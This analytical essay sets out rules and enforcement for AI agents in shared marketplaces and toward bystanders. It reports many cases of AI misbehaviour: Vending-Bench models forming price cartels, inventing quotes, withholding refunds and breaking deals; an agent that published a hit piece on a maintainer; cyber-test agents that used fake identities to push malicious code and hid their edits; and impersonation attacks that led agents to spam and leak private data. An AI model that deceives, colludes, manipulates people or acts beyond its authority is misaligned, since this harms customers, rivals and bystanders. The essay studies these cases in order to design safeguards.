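# Norms for how AI agents treat other agents and bystanders in shared environments

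## Agents, bystanders, norms and enforcement

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Companies and private users now use agents in places they share with other people's agents and the public, including online markets, code repositories, social platforms and the open web. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, point to marketing agents that compete for attention on social media, and to MoltBook, a platform where users' personal agents interact with one another. These agents work for different people, and one agent's actions can cost another's owner money or harm a person who never asked to deal with any of them. Norms for shared environments are rules about how an agent may treat the agents and people it meets. They are meant to limit such damage, and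 they need some means of enforcement.

### The parties

Suppose 1,000 seller agents from many firms compete in an online marketplace. Each agent writes listings, sets prices, answers questions and messages possible buyers. One of them sells kettles for a small shop. The shop is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it follows. The shop pays a software firm, the deployer, to configure the agent and put it to work in the marketplace. (A trader who sets up an agent alone is both principal and deployer.) The developer is the company that trained the model the agent runs on. It may not know the kettle shop exists, and hundreds of the other sellers may run on the same model. The host is the company that runs the marketplace. It controls the listing pages, the message system and the payments, and can set rules for all of them.

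A competing agent is one with a different principal whose gain can come at the kettle agent's expense. This includes the agents of all other kettle sellers but few, if any, agents of garden chair sellers.

Bystanders are people and organisations who are affected by an agent but haven't agreed to deal with it. A customer who opens a chat with the kettle agent has agreed to deal with it, but one who is only browsing and gets a message from it is a bystander, even though she has an account with the host. People with no account are also bystanders if an agent emails them or writes about them, as when a listing misquotes a product reviewer.

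Software cannot be embarrassed or taken to court, so it matters whom the rules ultimately bind. In *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) discuss a marketplace much like this one and say the rules bind the principals. They compare the agent to an accountant who prepares a business owner's government filing. The owner is responsible for the filing unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy.

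### How a useful agent does harm

These agents can harm people without malfunctioning. Suppose the kettle shop tells its agent to sell as many kettles as it can this month, and the agent messages 10,000 strangers. Twenty of them buy, at a profit of £5 each, so the shop makes £100, and the messages cost almost nothing to send. The other 9,980 people lose perhaps ten seconds each, or about 28 hours in total. The agent's goal doesn't include those hours, so by the measure its principal gave it, the agent did well. If all 1,000 sellers then write to the same 10,000 people, each person gets 1,000 messages and stops reading them, including the useful ones.

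Competing agents are at greater risk than strangers because hurting them can itself be profitable. The kettle shop gains nothing from the strangers' lost time, but it may win a sale that a rival loses. Ye and Steinhardt build this into their simulations by capping the total reward, so that one agent's gain comes at the others' expense. They also list earlier experiments in which competition alone caused harm. Social media agents rewarded for engagement learned to post misleading content, and pricing agents competing for profit settled on prices above the competitive level, so consumers paid more.

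Some principals will tell their agents to count other people's losses too, but a shop that does so alone loses sales to the shops that do not. This is the main argument for having a common rule rather than relying on good intentions.

### Norms, limits and preferences

A norm is a rule about what agents in an environment must, may or must not do, which they are able to break. The marketplace has two:

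- An agent must not file false claims against a rival's listing.
- An agent must not message people who have not opted in.

The false-claims norm exists because any seller can tell the host that a listing is counterfeit or mislabelled, and the host takes the listing down while it checks. A false claim removes a rival's listing for a day or two, and the accuser loses almost nothing by making it. The norm protects competing agents and the firms behind them, while the opt-in norm protects bystanders.

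Agents can break a norm but not a hard technical limit. If the listing form accepts at most 200 characters, no agent can post 201, so the host has no violations to detect, judge or punish. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, call norms soft constraints for this reason, and their definition of a normative multi-agent system requires that agents "can decide whether to follow" the norms. Noriega and colleagues remark that a constraint no agent could violate would look more like a law of physics.

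A norm also differs from a preference, however widespread, because people demand that others follow it. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives the example of coffee. Plenty of people take milk in theirs without demanding that others do, but they do demand that others queue for it. The paper counts an instruction as a norm only if enough members of the community already follow it and demand that others follow it. Requiring that members already follow it suits norms that have grown up among people over time. That requirement seems too strict for a host that publishes a rule on opening day, before any agent has had the chance to obey, and the definition used for the marketplace drops it. The demand is worth keeping because it separates norms from habits. If half the sellers end their listings with an exclamation mark and nobody demands it, a seller who leaves it out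 has wronged nobody.

### Regimentation and enforcement

A host has two broad ways to make a norm hold. Regimentation means designing the environment so that the forbidden action is impossible. Enforcement means leaving the action possible and responding to it afterwards. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) divides enforcement into checking and reacting, each of which needs its own norm. In the paper's example, one norm forbids an organ transplant organisation to use racial data when it allocates organs. A check norm tells an inspector to make random checks every two months, and a reaction norm requires a fine for a hospital when someone has used the data. A sanction is a penalty, such as this fine, that an agent or its deployer bears because the agent broke a norm.

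The opt-in norm is easy to regiment within the host's message system, which can block messages to anyone who is not on the opt-in list. But the kettle agent may also have an ordinary email account, which the host does not control. Noriega and colleagues make the same distinction. A bank can make it impossible to overdraw an account, because the account is an entry in its own computer, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than he has.

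Regimentation cannot prevent false claims, because whether a claim is false depends on the condition of the kettle, which cannot be checked through a web form. The host could abolish claims altogether, but that would also block honest claims about kettles that catch fire.

Even where regimentation is possible, it can be a poor choice. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that makes damaged deliveries impossible by having every addressee open the parcel and confirm its condition while the courier waits. This guarantees that parcels arrive undamaged, but it slows the post. Bench-Capon, in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms*, adds that there is sometimes an overriding reason to break a norm. His example is a railway tunnel that only one train may enter at a time. If a train gets stuck inside, sending in another, slowly, may be the only way to get the passengers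 out. Similarly, if the kettle shop in the marketplace learns that one model can electrocute its owner, its agent ought to warn every buyer, whether or not they have opted in. A filter that cannot distinguish a safety recall from an advertisement will block that warning.

Enforcement leaves room for that, at a price. The harm comes first and the response later, if anyone notices. An agent that expects a small or unlikely sanction may find the violation worth it, so the size of the sanction takes some calculation. There is also the question of who checks the checker. Grossi and colleagues work through this with chess. A chess program will not let a player move a rook like a bishop. With a flawless referee instead, a player can make the illegal move, perhaps to distract the opponent, but never gets away with it. With a human referee the player might, and so the tournament needs a committee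 to correct the referee, and nobody has yet said who corrects the committee. They put the general point in a formula, where S is the set of norms that the host wants to hold:

Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

Norms that the host cannot regiment (make impossible to break) need further norms about checking for violations and reacting to them, and someone can break those too.

Grossi and colleagues thought that electronic institutions could stop after one round of enforcement, since the designer would program the referee and could trust it. They noted in a footnote that this depended on the state of the art. Such trust now looks doubtful, because a host with 1,000 sellers is likely to hand the checking to a language model or rely on peer reports, in which one agent tells the host that another has broken a norm. Ye and Steinhardt tested peer reports in simulated populations where half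 the agents were bad actors, using a very crude rule that removed an agent as soon as anyone reported it. In two of their three environments, when the bad actors ran on badly trained models, the rule removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as bad ones, because the bad ones filed false reports against competitors. Most hosts will probably use a mixture, as Grossi and colleagues expected, with a few norms regimented (made impossible to break) and the rest enforced.

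### Where these ideas come from

The research dates back to work on robots in the early 1990s. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a plan to fill a new building at Stanford with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could plan for all the robots, and robots that had to negotiate at every crossing might spend nearly all their time negotiating. The paper proposes a social law, a restriction that all the programmers accept in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path. If every robot complies, none meet head-on, so they don't need to negotiate.

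They proved results about such laws for robots on an n by n grid. For robots that cannot sense each other, they give a law that sends all of them round the whole grid in one snaking loop. This prevents collisions, but a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach a nearby square. If the robots can sense their immediate neighbours, a looser law also prevents collisions and lets them plan nearly direct routes. What a law can require therefore depends on what its subjects can perceive. A ban on littering, in their example, works only if people can recognise litter and public places. The opt-in norm likewise works only if an agent can find out who has opted in. If the host publishes no list, even careful agents will break the norm by accident.

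All of this work assumed that everyone obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that when each agent has a different designer, following some of the laws may be irrational. A separate line of work had started from the possibility of disobedience. Jones and Sergot (1995), in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, used the library regulations at Imperial College to argue that anyone who has to distinguish what ought to happen from what does happen needs some logic of obligation and permission. Formal languages for writing norms descend from this work. Noriega and colleagues also credit Jones and Sergot with bringing into the field the distinction between regimentation and what this report calls enforcement. The terms never became standard. Noriega and colleagues call enforcement "regulation", and Bench-Capon uses "enforcement" for making an action impossible,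 which is the reverse of its meaning here.

### Four places where a rule can act

Bench-Capon uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's story of two machine gunners who must hold off an enemy but would each rather run. The army can chain them to their guns (regimentation), shoot deserters (a sanction), or train soldiers to prefer staying. AI agents are also trained, so a rule can shape their behavior before they reach any marketplace. A rule can be applied in four places: the model's training, the deployer's instructions, the host's environment and the law.

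The developer controls a model's training, which can affect how well every agent running on that model follows norms. Ye and Steinhardt trained one version of a model further on bad advice and insecure code and another on good advice and secure code, then gave both the same written norms. The badly trained version broke the norms substantially more often, although its extra training had nothing to do with the marketing, chatbot and fishing tasks in the simulations. A host that reads only an agent's instructions would see no difference between the two versions.

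The instructions come from the deployer, often on the principal's behalf, and they are the easiest place to put a rule. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared rules written in the instructions with rules built into the environment. In its tests, an agent working for one firm holds a confidential file. A specialist at another firm would do the job better, but the file may not go there without approval. Each arrangement ran 384 times. Without any rule, the agent made a forbidden transfer in 46 runs. A brief written rule reduced that to 27 runs, and under a detailed one the agent never attempted a forbidden transfer. With a software guard that checked the file's original permission, the agent attempted one in 51 runs, and the guard blocked it every time. Another guard checked the file's current label, which the agent could change, and it let 22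 violations through.

The tests were small and synthetic, with at most six actions per run. Zero in 384 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. I would not apply the percentages to a marketplace.

Guards in general depend on their records. For example, a message filter that checks an opt-in list protects nobody if a seller agent can add names to the list. Written rules have a different weakness, because the deployer who would have to write them often profits from leaving them out.

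Regimentation happens in the host's environment, as do most checking and sanctioning. These controls bind every seller, whatever its training or instructions, but only for actions that pass through the host's systems. The law also covers the email account and the firm that has already left the marketplace. Noriega and colleagues note that a government can step in against fraud even where buyers and sellers meet without a formal marketplace. Because the law acts on people and companies, it must first establish who is liable for what an agent did.

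How much each place can contribute depends on which agents are allowed in. In an open environment, agents can enter and leave without the host having vetted them or knowing who deployed them. Boella and colleagues report Davidsson and Johansson's conclusion that the more open an artificial society is, the more it has to rely on the agents' owners and designers for compliance, while in a closed one the people who run the environment can control compliance themselves. If the marketplace's host admits any seller agent, it comes to depend on training and instructions, the two places where it has the least influence.

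## Deciding what agents may not do to competing agents

A host cannot forbid everything that costs a rival money, because that would forbid competition. Suppose the kettle agent cuts its price from £30 to £27 and takes forty sales from another shop. The other shop may lose as much as it would if the agent had filed a false claim that took the shop's listing offline for the day. The host wants sellers to cut prices but not to file false claims, so it has to decide what to forbid by looking at how the agent won the sales rather than how much the other shop lost.

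### A test for harm

A workable test is whether the agent would still gain if everyone involved knew the facts and the agent left its rival's property alone. An agent selling kettles passes if it cuts its price, because announcing the cut would only bring buyers sooner. Clearer photographs, quicker answers and a longer guarantee pass for the same reason. An agent fails if it opens 5,000 chats with a rival's agent so that real customers wait an hour for a reply, because it gains only by tying up a system that belongs to someone else.

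"Everyone involved" has to include the host and the customers. When the kettle agent reports a rival's genuine kettle as counterfeit, the rival knows the report is false, but the host believes it and takes the listing down.

But the part about facts needs narrowing. Suppose the kettle shop has found a factory that charges £12 a kettle where everyone else pays £16. If its rivals knew, they would switch factories and the shop would lose its advantage. Keeping the factory's name secret is not harm, and firms that had to publish such discoveries would stop looking for them. Only facts about which the agent misled somebody should count, whether it used a false statement or a true one chosen to leave a false impression. For example, a rival may have recalled a kettle last year, but an agent that tells buyers so while they look at a different model is misleading them. In practice, the host asks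 whether the agent would still have made the gain without the deception and the interference.

Bluffing is harder to judge. Suppose the kettle agent wants to buy 200 surplus kettles from a rival and says it will pay no more than £15 each, although its shop would go to £18. If the rival knew this, it would hold out for more, so the false statement could save the shop up to £600. Most traders would still call this ordinary bargaining, because both sides expect a declared limit to be a bluff, and a competent negotiator discounts it. Now suppose the agent claims that another seller has offered the same kettles at £14, when nobody has. The rival cannot discount this claim so easily, because real offers of this kind are common and it makes sense to respond to them.

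A host has good reason to ban invented quotes but not false claims about an agent's limit. It can check a quote by asking the agent to produce it, but to prove that a declared limit was false, it would have to see the shop's private instructions. Banning both statements would do little harm to trade, though, since an agent can always offer £15 without claiming that £15 is its limit.

The test has a gap when agents share resources. Suppose the marketplace can handle 60,000 stock checks an hour and the kettle agent sends 50,000 of them, so other sellers' listings go out of date. The kettle agent seems to pass, because it lied to nobody and no rival owned the stock checks. The property part of the test only works once somebody has decided who owns what. Here the host can allot 60 checks an hour to each of the 1,000 sellers and block any checks beyond that. It should give the shares to principals,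 not agents, or a firm could start fifty agents and collect fifty shares. If one agent shuts down another on the same machine to free memory, the test applies without any such allocation, because the stopped program already belonged to somebody else.

### Vending-Bench Arena

*Vending-Bench 2*, a vending machine simulation from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, provides an unusually detailed record of agents competing under weak supervision. A model starts with $500, runs one simulated machine for a year, and is scored on its final bank balance. It has to find suppliers, bargain with them, set prices and deal with complaints. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

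Vending-Bench Arena is the competitive version of Vending-Bench. Each agent runs its own machine at the same location, which leads to price wars, according to Futurism. Agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. In the July 2026 round, they could tell that their rivals were AI systems but not which models, because each went by a human name. Simulated customers nearly always buy whatever is cheapest. The instructions tell each model to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance, which a model could reasonably interpret as permission to use harsh tactics against its rivals.

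Agents can also report one another to the location's management. In July, every message to management received the same automatic reply, "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon", according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Management never acted. A marketplace host that opened a complaints address but assigned nobody to read it would be in much the same position.

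In a game played in February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 talked all three of its competitors into a cartel that fixed prices at $2.50 and $3.00 an item, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers, and when one ran out of stock, it sold goods to that rival at markups of 22% to 75%.

Steering a rival to a bad supplier fails the test, because it works only while the rival believes the advice. The markups pass, though they look uncomfortable. The rival could see the price and its own stock, and it presumably bought because an empty machine would have earned even less. A ban on charging desperate rivals more would also give sellers less reason to hold spare stock, so the rival might find nothing to buy. The case for prohibition is stronger when the seller caused the shortage, for instance by recommending a supplier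 it knew would never deliver, because the seller then profits from a lie.

In a later round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 invented quotes when it bargained with suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested for faulty goods. GPT-5.5 cited real prices and refunded everyone, but it took part in price cartels.

The next model in the series behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no sign of the deception or power-seeking (attempts to gain control over others) that the testers had seen in recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a partial relapse. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing distributor's lower quote and planned to turn a rival into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. In five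 runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 refused them.

The July round put Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechFeed gives a sequence of moves:

- Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15, and then sold it at $2.14.
- Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it, and matched the lower price.
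- Sol asked management to punish Opus 5.
- Opus 5 suggested that each machine sell different products.
- Opus 5 turned down another price floor because it might break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels.
- Opus 5 offered a truce, while its private reasoning recorded a plan to go on undercutting the rivals on the goods with the best margins.

Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. In one case, Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi. This fails the test because Opus 5 gained from Kimi's belief that the deal still held. A duty to give notice before leaving an agreement would have removed that gain and still let Opus 5 change its mind.

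Some press accounts give the wrong balance for this round. TechRepublic describes $11,182 as the result of a year of competition, but on Andon Labs' leaderboard, $11,181.87 is Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone. In the Arena, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Kimi K3 (about $3,200).

In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 played four Arena games and also ran vending machines alone. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of them colluded but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed with suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments. Suppliers are not competitors, but the same test works for them, since a supplier that knew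 about a duplicate shipment would ask for it back.

A host can't use these results to estimate how often agents would misbehave in a real marketplace, because each round had only a handful of runs and the models often knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. The results do give a host a good list of tactics to write rules about, since the models came up with them on their own.

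### Price-fixing

Agents in a successful cartel treat one another well. Suppose twenty kettle sellers each pay £20 for a kettle, and competition has pushed the price down to £25. Together they sell 10,000 kettles a month and make a monthly profit of £50,000. Their agents then agree to charge £30. Monthly sales fall to 9,000, but profit rises to £90,000. The remaining buyers pay £45,000 more in total, and 1,000 people who would have bought a kettle at £25 go without.

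Every seller knows the terms and nobody has touched anybody's property, so the agreement passes a test that covers only the treatment of rivals. But it hurts buyers, and a buyer who agrees to deal with the kettle agent has not agreed to its arrangement with nineteen others. For any deal between competitors, the host therefore also needs to ask whether they profit by taking away a choice that customers would otherwise have had.

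Cartels are an exception to the usual rule that agents should keep their word. When Sol proposed a floor of $2.15 and charged $2.14, it deceived its rivals but saved its customers a cent. TechRepublic's account makes clear that the broken agreements in the July round were largely truces in price wars, so keeping them would have made drinks more expensive. The count of 11, 2 and 1 is therefore a poor measure of harm, though it is a fair measure of how far a rival could trust each model. A host that punished every broken agreement would be helping to enforce cartels. The better rule is to treat agreements on price as void and make it a violation to propose or accept one. The ordinary duty to keep promises can then cover deals that leave customers no worse off, such as sharing a delivery van.

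Peer reports are unlikely to uncover a cartel, because the members all profit from it. They may even help to maintain one. Sol's complaint to management came after Opus 5 had matched its price cut, which is what a host would want a competitor to do. A management that took the complaint at face value would have punished it. (Outright false reports against rivals are a problem for whoever judges the reports.)

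The wording of the rule matters because the models were good at finding other names for price-fixing. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 calling it unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation", and later in the same run planning to pass it off as "market stabilization". Opus 5 balked at a price floor but proposed dividing up the products, which gives each seller a small monopoly, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A rule against price floors alone would miss both schemes. The host should forbid competing agents to agree on what any of them will charge customers, how much they will sell, or who will sell what to whom. It should still let them agree on prices for goods they sell to each other, because otherwise the kettle agent could not buy its rival's surplus.

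Even a plain rule seems likely to help. In one run, Opus 4.8 noticed that agents could report unfair behavior and that no rule prohibited price coordination, and it went ahead with coordinating prices. It raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and often threatened price wars against agents that charged less than the agreed price. On another occasion, it declined to collude because it was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs thought its refusals came more from fear of consequences than from ethics. That is a disappointing trait in a model, but a host can use it because the host controls the consequences.

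Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that its limits depended on how easily others could detect an act rather than how much harm the act would do. If so, violations will be most common where hosts' checking is weakest, and collusion is a prime example. In other business simulations that the company ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Part of the difference is that Fable 5 sent about six times as many messages to other agents, but the share of its messages about coordination was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

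A ban on agreements will not always prevent high prices, because pricing agents can end up charging them without an agreement, as they did in the earlier work that Ye and Steinhardt cite. A host cannot reasonably forbid the kettle agent to look at the prices on other listings, so the host will sometimes find high prices but no message that shows an agreement.

### Whether decent conduct costs profit

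If honest agents earn much less than dishonest ones, principals will push against any rule that requires honesty. The Arena offers some support for that worry. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but made less money, both alone and in competition. Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut by falsely telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, according to Claude World. In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 counted unpaid refunds as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars.

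Opus 4.8 seems to have failed mostly for reasons unrelated to honesty. Andon Labs found that it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a supplier's "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and it priced a Coke well above its competitors' and kept the price there after sales had stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. When the testers lowered its reasoning effort slightly, it did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

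Bargaining is the exception. Opus 4.7 negotiated supplier prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.7 invented price quotes, so some of that difference may be the cost of honesty, but nobody has measured how much.

Other rounds had the opposite result. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices and paying its refunds. Fable 5 lied and colluded but still finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. TechRepublic reports that in July, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while Sol paid $655 and won. Matching Sol's refunds would have cost Opus 5 about $108 more per run, roughly 1.5% of its final balance.

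The September winner, GPT-6 Sol, fits this pattern less neatly. It won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. It kept goods it had not paid for, but its opponents also deceived suppliers, so dishonesty alone is unlikely to explain its lead.

All these comparisons are between different models, whose differences in skill affect earnings far more than a few refunds do. A better experiment would run the same model many times against the same rivals, with and without an instruction to be honest. Until someone does that, the most likely interpretation is that lying often earns a seller slightly more when nobody checks, and that competence earns it much more. A host therefore shouldn't rely on competition to weed out liars, but it also doesn't need to fear that a rule against lying will ruin its sellers.

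### What is owed to the agent itself

So far this section has treated the rival agent as a stand-in for the shop that runs it, and on one view it is never more than that. If the agent selling kettles shuts down a competitor's agent, it wrongs the competitor, which loses a day's sales and should receive any compensation. Lying to the agent is likewise a way of lying to the firm. Nobody has shown that present agents have experiences that can go badly for them, and people who hold this view see no more reason to be honest with an agent for its own sake than with a cash register. They can also make the practical objection that a firm can copy its agent a thousand times in an afternoon, and if each copy had claims of its own, the firm with the most copies would have the most claims.

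The opposing view has two versions. The first, based on welfare, holds that if an agent might have interests, people should take easy precautions against harming it, even before anyone knows for sure. The second is based on the agent's role. Unlike the cash register, an agent that bargains for months, makes promises and relies on other agents' promises is taking part in practices where people normally owe one another honesty, and some philosophers would say that taking part creates the obligation. Critics reply that the agent relies on promises only for its principal's sake, so a broken promise leaves nobody but the principal worse off. The disagreement depends on whether anything can go well or badly for an agent apart from its principal's business, and there is no agreed way to find out.

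Whether agents themselves are owed anything makes no difference to most marketplace rules, because whatever harms an agent also harms a principal who can complain. It matters when there is no such principal, as when the firm behind a garden chair agent goes bankrupt and the agent keeps running. If agents are owed nothing, the host may delete it once the creditors have no use for it, but a real chance that it has interests gives the host some reason to pause it and keep a copy. The same question arises when a shop sells its business and allows the buyer to erase its old agent. A host that is unsure can require agents to be paused rather than deleted, since storing a copy usually costs little.

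Another reason for honesty towards agents holds on either view. A seller agent often cannot tell whether a person or a program is answering its messages. Arena agents used human names, and in an open marketplace some small traders will still reply to messages themselves. If the norm protected only people, the kettle agent would have to guess each time whether it was allowed to lie. It is simpler to forbid it to deceive any competing seller.

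## Deciding what agents may not do to bystanders

The kettle agent's 10,000 unwanted messages pass the test for harm to rivals, since all of them may be true and they take nothing the strangers own. But the strangers never agreed to spend their time reading the messages. A rule that protects bystanders therefore has to depend on what people have consented to, as well as on how the agent made its gain.

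### How a bystander differs from a rival

A rival seller chose to enter the marketplace and accepted the host's rules. It expects to lose some sales, and it benefits from the same freedom to compete that sometimes hurts it. Its agent watches the listings all day and can file a peer report within seconds.

The product reviewer whom a listing misquotes is in a much worse position. She has no contract with the seller or the host. She may never see the listing, and if she does, she may not realise that software wrote it. The host's complaints form may require an account, which she doesn't have.

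Technical skill does not always help bystanders identify who sent an agent. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, the company did not know who had sent them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own, and it said so publicly the next day.

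Around the marketplace, agents could harm bystanders in six main ways:

- Unwanted contact: the kettle agent messages people who never opted in.
- Deception about being an AI: it poses as a happy customer on a cooking forum.
- Damage to reputation: it writes that a reviewer takes bribes.
- Exposure of private data: it shows one buyer's address to another.
- Use of other people's computers: it runs its price comparisons on a stranger's server.
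- Small burdens that add up: each of the 1,000 sellers asks the same reviewer for one small correction.

A host should write its norms about acts like these rather than the resulting harm, because models are bad at identifying the harm. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models read synthetic records of unsafe agent behavior and pick the main harm from ten categories. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, got 30% right, while a small model trained for such work got 41%. Newer models may do better, but checking whether a recipient was on the opt-in list doesn't require identifying the harm.

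### Damage to reputation

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular open-source Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed its pull request. As Willison (2026) recounts, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code, partly to reduce the burden on its volunteers. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, and writing it up took him longer than doing it himself would have.

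The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later, in a statement that Shambaugh reproduces in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent mentioned someone's comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted alone, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person posing as an AI wrote it.

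The agent's instruction file included directions to have strong opinions, not to stand down and to champion free speech. It also included the norm "Don't be an asshole", which arguably covered the case but was far too vague to help, since an agent can easily present a personal attack as a stand against unfairness.

The post persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted an AI tool had made them up. The agent published an apology but left the attack online.

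After the post about Shambaugh, the best norm to add is that an agent must not publish anything critical about a named private person until its principal has read and approved the text. If the agent acted alone, this norm would have prohibited the post. If the operator wanted the attack, it would at least have made one person answerable for it. Approval would take a few minutes of the principal's time, and the agent could still have argued for its code on the pull request, where the other maintainers would have seen both sides. Requiring Shambaugh's consent would go too far, because then no agent could help anyone write a negative review. A ban on false statements about named people would have covered only the invented facts in the post, and an agent can also punish someone by publishing a selection of true ones.

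Requiring approval does little to protect bystanders if an agent cannot tell who is giving it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, a shared chat server and their own virtual machines. In one test, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, claimed that a man named Haman Harasha was planning violence, and told Ash to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list and more, and tried to post the claim on MoltBook. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so the email probably defamed no living person, but recipients complained of spam. The study aimed to show that such failures can happen and does not report how often they do.

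Ash also got into trouble over a fair complaint. It had published an account of its first week that named six researchers without asking them. One of them objected, and Ash offered to take his name out, a reasonable remedy, but he refused and kept demanding more. Ash wiped the researchers' names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute. A host that gives bystanders a way to complain should therefore fix the remedy in advance, for example by having the agent remove the name within a day and pass any further demand to a person.

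### False identities

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In 122 runs in July 2026, it gave seven models a challenge on simulated networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations on the live internet during 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

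In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files to real people, trying to get them or their coding tools to run them. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

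Nobody had told the agents to do any of this, or not to. AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid models trained to behave well from using social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This explains part of the behavior, but some agents went outside the rules even with correct instructions. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so the rate is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

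Two norms would have covered most of these actions. An agent must not invent people or pose as a person, and it must not contact anyone outside its task unless its principal has authorised the contact. Both must apply by default, because no deployer can list in advance all the strangers an agent might find useful. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test, but a host can require agents in its own environment to treat everyone as real unless it has told them otherwise.

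From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The comments were meant to change the poster's mind. The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. The forum's users had not consented to the experiment and did not know about it, so they spent time on, and sometimes sympathized with, people who did not exist.

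The forum already had a rule against undisclosed AI comments, which plainly covered the experiment. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the experiment impossible because people argue differently with a machine. That may be true, but it is a reason to run a different experiment, with volunteers who know that some of the accounts may be AI. The researchers also said they had read every comment before posting it. If so, the system was barely an agent, and a disclosure rule that exempted comments checked by a person would have allowed all of them.

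### Private data and other people's computers

Shapira and colleagues planted an email with a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox that an agent called Jarvis managed. Jarvis refused when a stranger asked for the number. The stranger then asked for the whole email, and Jarvis sent it unredacted. A norm against revealing identity numbers would have helped here only if it also applied to any document that contained one.

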